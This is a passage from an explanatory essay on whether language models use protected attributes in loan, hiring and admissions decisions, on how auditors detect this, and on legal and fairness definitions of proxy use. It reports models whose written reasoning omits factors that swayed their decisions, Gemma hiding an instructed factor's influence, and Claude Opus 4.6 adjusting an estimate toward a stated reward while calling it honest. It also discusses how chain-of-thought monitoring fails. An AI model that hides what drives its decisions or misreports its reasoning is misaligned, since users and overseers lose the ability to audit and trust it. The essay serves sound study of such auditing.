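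The sizes of the shifts are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict tests miss borderline effects. Strict tests reduce the number of effects found, but they tend to exaggerate the size of those that pass, because an effect is more likely to pass when chance has inflated it. When the researchers wrote three new sets of pairs to test Gemma 3 12B's hiring decisions, the advantage for women ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points.

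### A loan application with one sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions also depended on religion. The two versions of each application had identical finances but different stated religious affiliations. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the researchers' example, it did not cite religion in either decision. It rejected one version, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

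The imbalance across all the pairs shows that religion affected Claude's decisions. A single pair is weak evidence, because the researchers sampled each response with some randomness and Claude might have decided differently on a second reading of the same application.

The same randomness affects the citation rate. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, but some of those flips had nothing to do with religion, so Claude had no religious influence to report in them. The size of the shift and its p-value imply that the surplus of flips favouring minority religions made up at least a quarter of all flips. Even if every citation fell within that surplus, Claude would have cited religion in fewer than half of those cases.

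The case is good evidence that Claude used religion without citing it, but not that Claude inferred it to serve another goal. The application stated the religion, so Claude did not have to infer it. The loans also have no known outcomes, so nobody can say whether relying on religion made the decisions better or worse at predicting repayment.

### Which factors do models cite?

Models cited most of the factors that affected their decisions. The researchers report that 99 factors had a significant effect on QwQ-32B's loan decisions, and the model mentioned 96 of them. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location every time.

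The uncited effects were much smaller. A factor that shifts 3% of decisions probably does so in close cases, where the rest of the application provides reasonable grounds for either answer. The model can then write a plausible argument for whichever answer the factor favoured.

Whether a model cites a factor also depends on the task. In a hiring test, proficiency in English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. In loan decisions, it had an effect of 2 to 5 points in three models, which seldom cited it. An auditor who had read only the hiring responses would have expected the models to cite it in loan decisions too.

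Arcuschin and colleagues found no sign that extra training in reasoning made a model's text a better guide to its loan decisions. They compared QwQ-32B, which had this training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started from the same base model but did not. Each model had three unverbalised biases and verbalised about 97% of the factors that mattered. In earlier work by Chua and Evans, reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. That benefit may not have carried over to the loan decisions because a hint in a prompt is an obvious thing to comment on.

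### Grok's reasoning about diversity

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. In university admissions, it mentioned a factor the researchers labelled "perceived minority" in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

GPT-4.1 nevertheless admitted applicants 2.6 percentage points more often when their applications suggested that they belonged to a minority. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the bias "operates identically" in Grok, but they never measured it there. Their search discards any factor that a model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, without testing whether the factor changes decisions. So neither Grok's lack of unverbalised biases in admissions nor its frequent comments about race show whether race affected its decisions.

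Grok's written reasoning is still informative because it treated ethnicity inferred from names as relevant to admission. It described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and wrote that this "adds diversity value". It inferred Vietnamese heritage from another applicant's surname and noted that this would not bring a boost for being an underrepresented minority. The prompt had asked Grok to act as an admissions officer at a highly selective university and to weigh academic and personal information, but had not mentioned diversity.

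Grok seems to spell out an instrumental intermediate here, inferring ethnicity from a name and then treating it as serving a further goal. Grok came up with that goal itself, perhaps because so much writing about American admissions discusses it. The example doesn't fit the definition perfectly, though. The bank's model uses sex only as evidence about default, but ethnic diversity is partly a matter of ethnicity, so the attribute here is close to being part of the goal.

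Grok's loan decisions also mentioned demographics, but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". That could be accurate, or ethnicity could have affected the decisions anyway. To find out, the bank would have to change the applicant's name and compare the decisions, or intervene on the model's activations.

### When the model needs its reasoning to answer

A model's written reasoning may mislead because the model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards. Some researchers have therefore argued that the reasoning becomes trustworthy on tasks too hard for the model to do without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using problems that included a difficult medical diagnosis. They counted the reasoning as necessary for a case if the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing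 it correctly when it had to answer immediately.

They then measured how often the model got the diagnosis right with an attribute such as the patient's sex in the record (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The share of correct answers that must have depended on the attribute is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, if a model were right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, sex would have contributed to at least a fifth of its correct answers. In the experiment, sex contributed to at least 19% of correct answers, but the models almost never cited it.

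Here the attribute helped the model reach the correct diagnosis, and doctors openly use sex in diagnosis, so it is hard to explain the omission as an attempt to hide something improper. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's sex into account within a single step. They expect written reasoning to be reliable only about factors that take many consecutive steps to work through. If they are right, monitoring written reasoning is poorly suited to detecting the use of sensitive attributes, because guessing a person's sex or ethnicity from a name takes very little work.

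### Newer models

Developers now test how much their models' reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a second model, reading only Astra's reasoning, was worse at working out what Astra had done and why than it was with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length.

In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, so an auditor should read the answer as well as the reasoning. The test does not concern race or sex, but Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in loan decisions.

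Anthropic's system cards generally report that the reasoning of recent Claude models is faithful. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual tests can establish this, because recent models tend to ignore planted hints, which leaves no influence for their reasoning to disclose. They therefore looked for influences that models do respond to. In one experiment, a user asks how many spots all the world's giraffes have and adds that an estimate below 40 million will send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was giving its honest estimate. A Qwen model given a similar bet wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause.

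For Claude and other commercial models, Betley and colleagues mostly relied on summaries of the reasoning, because the companies don't show users the full text. A summary can leave out a reason the model wrote down. The researchers also examined the full reasoning for some Claude models and tasks.

Neither of these studies tested demographic attributes, and recent audits that tested them found little effect on decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the difference between the shortlisting rates for Black and White candidates was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of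 error of less than half a point. That rules out a gap as large as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found, at least on average across these models and CVs.

Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off where they could, so their results contain almost no written reasoning to compare with the decisions. They also used only 12 base profiles for each task, and names are a weak cue. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) likewise found no significant effect of demographic cues on how GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored and ranked CVs, but warns that this doesn't imply the models are unbiased. Changing the cues altered the shortlists no more than rerunning the same model did, and random variation that large can hide a small effect. If an attribute has no effect on a model's decisions, reasoning that leaves it out is accurate.

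### Telling a model not to mention an attribute

If a company instructs or trains its model never to mention race or sex, the model's written reasoning would change, but its decisions may not. To check that their search worked, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans based on a particular factor, to justify every decision on standard financial grounds, and never to mention the factor or anything related to it. In 34 of 40 such set-ups, the search found that the factor was shifting decisions while the reasoning seldom cited it. In the other six, the factor also shifted decisions, but the checking model classified the reasoning as having cited it, apparently by mistake.

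Gemma was instructed to use the factor, so the experiment shows that a model can hide a factor's influence, but not that a ban on mentioning the factor would lead it to do so. A direct test would run the same pairs of applications with and without the ban and compare the shifts in the decisions.

Some evidence suggests that models have learned to be careful mainly when an attribute is obvious. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that open-weight models mostly avoided stereotyped answers when a question stated a person's identity or signalled it with a name, but did much worse when the question only implied it through typical characteristics. Asking models for an explanation does not reliably reduce bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models assessed anonymised CVs that still contained subtle cues to ethnicity and gender, and requiring a written rationale reduced bias in some models and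 increased it in others.

Avoiding the subject of a protected attribute can itself lead to unequal treatment. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic models how far to trust a report they could not verify, and varied only the description of the person who made it. The models often declined to judge the person when the description included a protected attribute. An auditor would find no prejudiced statement in a refusal, but whether the models considered a report still depended on who made it.

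## Can permitted and prohibited use be told apart inside a model?

An auditor who finds that a model uses an attribute still has to judge whether that use is acceptable. A doctor may consider a patient's sex when diagnosing an illness, but many laws forbid lenders from considering an applicant's sex when setting an interest rate. Researchers have therefore tried to define unacceptable use precisely enough for an auditor to check. Some definitions depend on whether the attribute appears in the steps of the model's computation. Others depend on how the attribute affects the decision through factors outside the model, such as a person's schooling or job.

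### Four ways to decide on a loan

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) compares four small decision trees that a bank might use. The applicants live in four zip codes, two predominantly White (*w*₁ and *w*₂) and two predominantly Black (*b*₁ and *b*₂). The bank also knows how interested each applicant is in a loan, which is unrelated to race.

The first tree uses race explicitly and lends to White applicants. The second infers race from the zip code and lends to people in *w*₁ and *w*₂. The third lends to people in *w*₁ and *b*₁, which might both be suburbs, so it uses the zip code but not race. The fourth infers race and masks it by favouring *w*₁ and *w*₂ while also offering loans to Black applicants who have little interest in borrowing and would probably decline, so that White and Black applicants receive offers equally often.

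Datta and colleagues define proxy use as a step in a program that is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output. They measure association with entropy, written *H*, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. If *X* is the result of the step and *Z* is the attribute, then

association = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

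Here *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty left about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *Z* together. The measure, called normalised mutual information, is 1 when each variable determines the other and 0 when they are independent.

To measure influence, an analyst splits the program into the step, *p*₁, and everything else, *p*₂. She picks two people at random, *x* and *x*′, and runs the program on *x* twice, once normally and once with the result that the step gives for *x*′. Influence is the probability that the decision changes:

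influence = P[*p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*)) ≠ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*′))]

We can get numbers for the four trees by assuming that the zip codes are equally common, each contains only one racial group, and half of each group has high interest.

| Tree | Step | Association of step with race | Influence of step | Association of decision with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Is the applicant White? | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
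| Inferred use | Is the zip code *w*₁ or *w*₂? | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No use | Is the zip code *w*₁ or *b*₁? | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Masked use | Is the zip code *w*₁ or *w*₂? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The influence is 0.5 throughout because a second applicant chosen at random gives the opposite answer half the time, and the opposite answer reverses the decision. The figures for the masked tree assume that the bank also turns away White applicants with low interest. If it lent to all White applicants, as the paper's description suggests, the decision would still have an association of 0.21 with race.

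An auditor who compared only approval rates could not tell the masked tree from the harmless one, so Datta and colleagues examine the program itself. But outside testing can also work if the auditor knows which applicants to check. Among applicants with high interest, the masked tree approves every White applicant and no Black applicants.

### Why association must run both ways

In the harmless tree, the zip code reveals each applicant's race and also influences the decision. If revealing race were enough to make something a proxy, this tree and almost any other model would count as using one, because an analyst can usually predict race from enough inputs combined. Datta and colleagues therefore also require that race predict the step. Race doesn't reveal which zip code a person lives in, so the zip code is not a perfect proxy.

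The zip code is still a partial proxy for race. Knowing an applicant's race leaves one of the two bits of uncertainty about the zip code, so the formula gives an association of 0.5. A search with a lower threshold would report the zip code as a proxy even in the harmless tree, and Datta and colleagues treat an association of 0.1 as relatively strong in their experiments.

The formula can also understate a link. If a step has a thousand equally common values, its measured association with sex is at most about 0.10, even if it identifies everyone's sex correctly. A network's internal estimate of sex could easily take that many values, so an analyst would have to round it before applying the formula.

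### Searching a model and repairing it

The detection algorithm calculates how strongly each expression in the program is associated with the attribute and how much that expression influences the output, using a data set that records the attribute. It then lists every expression that exceeds the thresholds for both measures. A person reviews the list and decides which uses are acceptable.

A second algorithm repairs an unacceptable use by testing what happens when the step, part of it, or a neighbouring branch is replaced with a constant. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing either the association or the influence below its threshold. The search and repair repeat until no unacceptable use remains.

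Datta and colleagues tried this on the Adult data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They trained a decision tree without gender, but its first test was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that test but replaced a later test on education with a constant, which made the relationship test much less influential.

In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the same researchers treated marital status as the sensitive attribute. They removed marital status and an obvious proxy for it, relationship status, then trained a new tree. The new tree still contained a proxy, a step combining age, sex and capital losses. The step's association with marital status and its influence on the output were both about 0.1.

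However, that step may improve the tree's predictions for reasons unrelated to marital status, since young people tend to earn less whether or not they are married. The definition of proxy use covers what a step is associated with and whether it affects the output, but not why it improves the predictions. An instrumental intermediate should meet the definition if the analyst divides the program in the right place, but so can a step that is useful for another reason.

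To test the search, the researchers trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol consumption. They inserted the alcohol tree at random positions in the grades tree, and the algorithm found it every time. The more influential the inserted tree was, the more the repair changed the model's predictions.

They also examined the rule in a lawsuit over promotions in the New Haven fire department, using the exam results of 118 firefighters. The association with race was 0.044 for the outcome of the whole rule, 0.051 for the lieutenants' branch and 0.060 for the captains' branch. They take this as a real case in which a combined result hides a stronger link in its parts. With so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

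### Identical decisions, different verdicts

A definition of proxy use that depended only on a model's inputs and outputs would avoid the question of where to cut the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four requirements that each seem reasonable:

1. If a model receives the attribute and the attribute influences its output, the model uses it.
2. If a model uses the attribute, it still does so after a calculation that gives the same values replaces one of its inputs.
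3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference.
4. If all of a model's inputs are independent of the attribute, the model does not use it.

The proof uses two independent variables, sex and *X*, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third variable, *Y*, is 1 when sex and *X* differ and 0 otherwise. The model receives *Y* and sex, and outputs 1 when those two differ and 0 otherwise.

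| Sex | *X* | *Y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If *Y* stays fixed, changing sex changes the output, so the model uses sex by the first requirement. The developers then add *X* as an input that the model ignores, and by the third requirement the model still uses sex. Next, they calculate *Y* from sex and *X* instead of supplying it, and by the second requirement the model still uses sex. The table shows that the output now always equals *X*. Sex no longer has any effect, so the developers can remove it as an input, and by the third requirement the model still uses sex. But by the fourth requirement the model does not use sex, because *X* is independent of sex.

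Datta and colleagues respond by judging the program as written. Two programs can always give the same answer, yet one that mixes sex into a calculation and then cancels it out has proxy use, while one that outputs *X* directly does not. Someone could instead reject the second requirement and say that a model doesn't use sex if sex cannot affect its output. But the second requirement is also the reason for treating a bank that infers race from zip codes like one that asks about race.

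Judging the program as written lets a bank change the verdict by rewriting it. Suppose the bank rewrites the masked tree to test the zip codes one at a time. It checks first for *w*₁ and then for *w*₂, and if either matches, it lends only to applicants with high interest. For any other zip code, it lends only to applicants with low interest. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but no test now picks out all the White applicants. Apart from the zip code itself, which has an association of 0.5 even in the harmless tree, no step has an association with race above 0.21.

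Datta and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that developers do not try to evade the search. But training could produce the scattered version without anyone intending it.

### Proxies spread over many variables

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, deal with scattered proxies in a simpler kind of model. A linear regression adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient:

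*Ŷ* = *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*X*ₙ

They define a component as any sum that takes between none and all of each term:

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*X*ₙ, with every *α* between 0 and 1

A component's association is its squared correlation with the attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the prediction's, Var(*P*) / Var(*Ŷ*). A model has infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues turn the search for proxies into an optimisation problem that a computer solves in less than a second. One version never misses a proxy but sometimes reports one that doesn't exist.

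The method was tested on a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which measures race directly. The sensitive attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The strongest association between any single variable and this difference was 0.73, but a component built from 58 variables reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Another component could vary 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions because the rest of the model cancelled most of its variation.

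Yeom and colleagues also let an analyst exempt one variable as a legitimate basis for decisions. A component is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy without that variable, and if its link to the attribute is not much stronger than the variable's own. They applied this to a model of the scores Chicago police use for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. After they exempted gang membership, which they consider a plausible cause of such involvement, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. In the crime model, exempting any one variable made little difference, because related variables could take its place.

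### What counts as a step in a neural network?

A neural network is also a program, but Datta and colleagues note that it would be far too long to search if written in their language. A harder problem is that nobody has agreed on how to divide a network into steps. An analyst might examine single neurons, whole layers, or directions that combine many neurons, and the choice can change the conclusion.

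The small network described earlier computes its default score as *h*₁ + *h*₂, and its activations reveal sex through *h*₁ − *h*₂. Suppose half the applicants are women, *h*₁ − *h*₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the score is unrelated to sex and has a variance of 1. On the measures that Yeom and colleagues use, each neuron alone then has an association of 0.5 with sex and an influence of 0.5. Searching through single neurons would therefore turn up two strong proxies. But swapping women's and men's positions along the direction that separates them changes no scores.

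Yeom and colleagues use an example to show why proxies that cancel out can matter. They imagine a police force that lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged group until the groups' average scores match. The other members still have their old, discriminatory scores. In the small network, however, the cancellation is exact for every applicant, so searching along directions gives the better answer.

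The probes and activation interventions described earlier test the same two conditions in a network, since a probe measures association and an intervention measures influence. Like the search through programs, they can miss proxy use if the neurons or directions the analyst examines are the wrong way to divide the network.

### Proxy variables and resolving variables

Definitions based on causal paths avoid this problem because they don't require dividing the model into steps. They depend on how the attribute affects the inputs and how the output responds to those inputs, so rewriting the program without changing that response makes no difference.

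Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask people to label the variables in a causal graph. One label, *resolving variable*, is for a variable that the attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and once researchers took this into account, women's acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination.

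A *proxy variable* is affected by the attribute but should not affect the decision, such as a person's name. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical viewpoint, in which every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, and a benevolent one, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A sceptic who regards employment as resolving would let the bank use it but would object to its use of purchases. Someone with the benevolent view would object to the use of purchases only after labelling them a proxy.

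A predictor *R* has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy *P* to different values leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged:

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

"Do" means that someone sets the variable rather than observing it. The bank's model without employment data fails this test if purchases are the proxy, because sending applicants shopping vouchers would change their scores. But a model that used purchases only as evidence of income would also fail, so we can't tell from this test whether the model inferred sex.

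Leaving a proxy out of the inputs may not remove its effect. Suppose that the attribute *A* and the proxy *P* both affect another feature, *X*:

*X* = *αA* + *βP* + noise

A linear predictor that uses only *X* still responds to *P*, because *P* affects *X*. The predictor can cancel that response only if it also takes *P* as an input and uses *X* − *βP*. The attribute can still affect the prediction through *αA*, which the benevolent viewpoint allows.

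*β* is hard to find because *A* affects both *X* and *P*, so an ordinary regression of *X* on *P* gives the wrong value. The analyst needs to know the causal structure. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test the procedure on data.

They also prove that statistics alone cannot always show whether a predictor is acceptable. Their proof constructs two worlds in which every person has the same recorded data. In the first, the attribute affects a feature *X*₁, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor uses *X*₁. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects another feature, *X*₂, and the best predictor adds the attribute to *X*₂. That sum always equals *X*₁, so each person gets the same prediction in both worlds. If *X*₁ is a resolving variable, however, the predictor is acceptable in the first world but not in the second.

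### Measuring the effect along one path

Often an attribute affects a decision in several ways, and people accept some of them but not others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a college that considers applicants' race and test scores. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities. These affect the score partly by preparing the applicant for college and partly in other ways, such as by giving access to test coaching. The college may accept the effect of preparation but not of coaching.

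A *path-specific effect* is the effect through one of these routes alone. To find the effect of race through coaching, an analyst first works out what opportunities an applicant would have had if she had been of another race. The analyst then calculates a new test score from those opportunities and the applicant's actual preparation, and applies the college's rule to that score and the applicant's actual race. The effect is the average change in the decision.

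This calculation requires equations that admissions records don't contain, describing how opportunities produce preparation and test scores. It also assumes that changing a person's race has a clear meaning. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes avoid this assumption by changing only the race that a decision-maker perceives, such as by changing the name on a job application.

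### When an unfair effect moves to a fair path

Even a correct path-specific effect can mislead an auditor. The earlier hiring model scored mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, although the reviewers it imitated valued the two degrees equally. Sex has a direct effect of two points on the reviewers' scores and no effect through the degree.

The model does not receive applicants' sex, so sex has no direct effect on its scores. But 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths, so sex now affects scores by 0.72 points through the degree. Removing the unfair direct effect has shifted part of it to this path. An auditor who considers degrees relevant to the job might label the path fair and approve the model.

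To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues compare the effect along the same path in the predictions and in the labels. The effect through the degree is 0.72 points in the model's scores and zero in the reviewers' scores, so the model introduced all of it. They warn that suppressing unfair paths during training could cause the same problem.

This can happen even when the labels are fair. Suppose reviewers give extra points for coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among male applicants. A model that receives only the degree will still give statisticians lower scores, because studying statistics is evidence of being a woman and therefore of having less coding experience. Sex is then an intermediate step in estimating a legitimate qualification.

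Comparing paths in this way comes closer to isolating instrumental use than measuring proxy use does. If half the applicants are women, the test "is the degree in maths?" has an association of 0.16 with sex and an influence of 0.5. If a maths degree really were worth more to the employer, both figures would stay the same, but the introduced effect would change because the reviewers' scores would also show an effect through the degree.

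Kilbertus and colleagues give no method for deciding which variables to label as proxies. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that an amplified effect can help people decide, but an auditor can calculate the effect only if she knows how the reviewers weighed degrees separately from sex.

### Do causal constraints make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to using these definitions as rules for designing decisions. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, including a disadvantaged group with fewer educational opportunities. The people choosing the admissions policy all wanted more graduates and differed only in how much weight they gave to admitting the disadvantaged group. For each of several causal definitions of fairness, the researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy would have both produced more graduates and admitted more students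 from the disadvantaged group.

The strictest form of path-specific fairness does worst. It requires that the chance of admission for applicants of any given race and test score stay the same if the effect of the unfair path is removed. But without that effect, disadvantaged applicants would tend to have higher scores, so a policy that rewards higher scores violates the requirement. In the simulation, the only policy that met it was to admit everyone with the same probability regardless of score, and counterfactual fairness led to the same policy.

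They prove that this result extends beyond the simulation. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse, according to everyone choosing the policy, than some other policy that admits no more people. "Almost every" means that a population drawn at random from a smooth distribution over all possible ones has zero probability of being an exception. The proof assumes that the people choosing agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group.

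The theorem covers only preferences about who gets in. Some people think it is wrong to penalise an applicant for lacking test coaching, regardless of the effect on the number of graduates. The theorem does not show that these people would prefer the alternative policy. That policy would also generally set different score cut-offs for different racial groups, which may be unlawful.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, or whether it would persist if small path-specific effects were allowed. It doesn't directly cover the test that Kilbertus and colleagues propose, which changes a proxy rather than the attribute itself. The objection is therefore strong against requiring a path-specific effect to be exactly zero, but much weaker against measuring the effect to find out what a model does.

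### The judgement that remains

All these definitions leave the final decision to people. Datta and colleagues call the person who makes it a "normative judgment oracle", and they give two examples that meet the same definition of proxy use but that they judge differently. A model trained on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women used low education as a proxy for religion when predicting contraceptive use, which they consider potentially worrying in targeted advertising. Another model used short study time as a proxy for students' drinking when predicting their grades, which they consider acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades.

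People also have to choose the thresholds. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, because an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. In a causal graph, people choose how to label the variables. One analyst may accept employment as a resolving variable because it affects whether borrowers can repay, while another may reject it because discrimination affects which jobs women get. They could disagree about the bank's model even if they agreed on every arrow in the graph and every number in the audit.

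An auditor with full access to the model might be able to show that it estimates applicants' sex, how accurate the estimates are, and how much they change the scores. Someone would still have to decide whether a lender may estimate sex to predict default.

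## Is it an excuse that the characteristic was only a means?

A bank that estimates applicants' sex and charges men more can argue that it used sex only to predict default. It can say that men default more often in its records, and that its managers would have stopped using sex once they had a better predictor. Judges have heard versions of this defence for about fifty years and have mostly rejected it where a statute protects the characteristic. Philosophers are more divided, and several hold that accurate use of a sensitive attribute is not wrong in itself.

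In nearly all the court cases, people openly chose to use the characteristic or something tied to it, so the judges did not have to decide whether a model's own inference counts as treating someone differently.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists call the bank's practice statistical discrimination. They contrast it with the discrimination Gary Becker described in 1957, in which an employer gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group he dislikes. Edmund Phelps, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), and Kenneth Arrow, in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), showed that an employer without that dislike can still treat equally able people differently.

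Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures ability with some random error. Let *t* be an applicant's score, *μ* the average ability in the applicant's group, and *r* the test's reliability, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If ability and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the applicant's ability is

estimate = *r* · *t* + (1 − *r*) · *μ*

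If a test has a reliability of 0.6, an applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 76 if their group's average is 70, and 72 if it is 60. A perfectly reliable test would make the group irrelevant, just as employment data made sex irrelevant to the bank.

Two groups with the same average can also fare differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 60, and the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The employer would estimate an applicant who scores 80 at 76 in the first group and 68 in the second, and an applicant who scores 40 at 44 and 52. The strongest members of the second group lose out because the employer can't rely on their scores as much.

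Arrow added that an employer's belief can create its own evidence. If employers expect one group to be less skilled, they offer its members fewer skilled jobs. Training then benefits them less, so fewer of them train, and the belief becomes accurate. An employer can therefore be right about a group's average skill and partly responsible for it. Phelps thought that discrimination harms its victims no less when it is statistical.

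### Accurate averages and individual pensions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more to its own pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

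The department had about as good a case for using an average as an employer could have. Nobody disputed the statistics, and no better information was available. Its lawyer told the US Supreme Court at oral argument that an individual's life expectancy is impossible to test.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die sooner than the average man, and those women would have taken home less pay for years and received nothing in return. He wrote that because the statute protects individuals, even "a true generalization about the class" did not justify charging them more.

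The department also argued that it had charged for longevity, not sex. Stevens replied that sex was the only factor in the calculation, and that the schedule separated men from women precisely but long-lived from short-lived employees only imperfectly. This particular reply would be weaker against a model that used sex as one of hundreds of factors.

Charging everyone the same means that men as a group subsidise women, but the majority answered that in group insurance the better risks always subsidise the worse ones. Unmarried workers, for example, help to pay for married workers' pensions. The majority said that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. It also noted that if accuracy were enough to justify the department's charges, employers could set contributions by race as well, because a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9.

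Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part, thought it irrational to suppose that Congress had meant to outlaw sex-based mortality tables, which had been in use since at least 1843. He argued that nobody fully knows why women live longer, and that classifying by sex takes all the unknown reasons into account. His argument explains well why a proxy is useful. The majority did not deny this, but held that Title VII contains no defence based on cost, so an employer can't rely on the proxy's usefulness.

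The ruling still allowed some uses of the same statistics. An employer could estimate the cost of its pension plan from the number of women on its staff. It could also set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy pensions on the open market. The Court refused to order refunds, partly because conscientious administrators might well have thought plans like the one in the case were lawful.

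Arizona then tried an arrangement in between, in which state employees chose among pension options run by companies the state had selected. Those companies, like every insurer in Arizona, paid women less per month. The Supreme Court ruled for the women again in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), according to *Equality in Pension Plans*, a commentary on the case.

### Good motives and further goals

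Exposure to lead can harm a fetus, so the battery maker Johnson Controls barred women from jobs with high exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. This motive was more sympathetic than balancing a pension fund, but in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), another Title VII case, the Supreme Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make the policy neutral. The company had excluded women based on sex and fertility, despite evidence that lead also harms men's reproductive systems. The Court added that decisions about future children belonged to the parents.

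*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is the judgment that deals most directly with means. In it, the US Supreme Court considered the cases of three employees who said that their employers had fired them for being gay or transgender. The employers argued that this had nothing to do with sex. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, imagined a manager who fires anyone known to be gay. At an office party, a model employee introduces their wife to this manager. Whether the employee keeps the job depends on whether the employee is a man or a woman. The manager cares about sexual orientation, but he has to use sex to work out who is gay, so sex is very close to an instrumental intermediate.

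Gorsuch held that such discrimination is unlawful "even if it is intended only as a means" to the employer's ultimate goal. He compared it to burning down a neighbour's house, which is arson even if the culprit only wants to improve the view.

The employer must still discriminate intentionally, but this requires only an intention to rely on sex, not a wish to harm women or men. To find out whether sex made a difference, a court changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes, much as researchers do when they intervene on a model's activations. Sex need be only one of the causes, so an employer would not escape liability by combining it with hundreds of other facts. This fills the gap in Stevens's reply.

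The employers in *Bostock* were trying to exclude a group, but Gorsuch thought the passage about means also applies to someone who only wants accurate predictions. In his account of *Manhart*, a further intention is no excuse, even "one as prosaic as seeking to account for actuarial tables".

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

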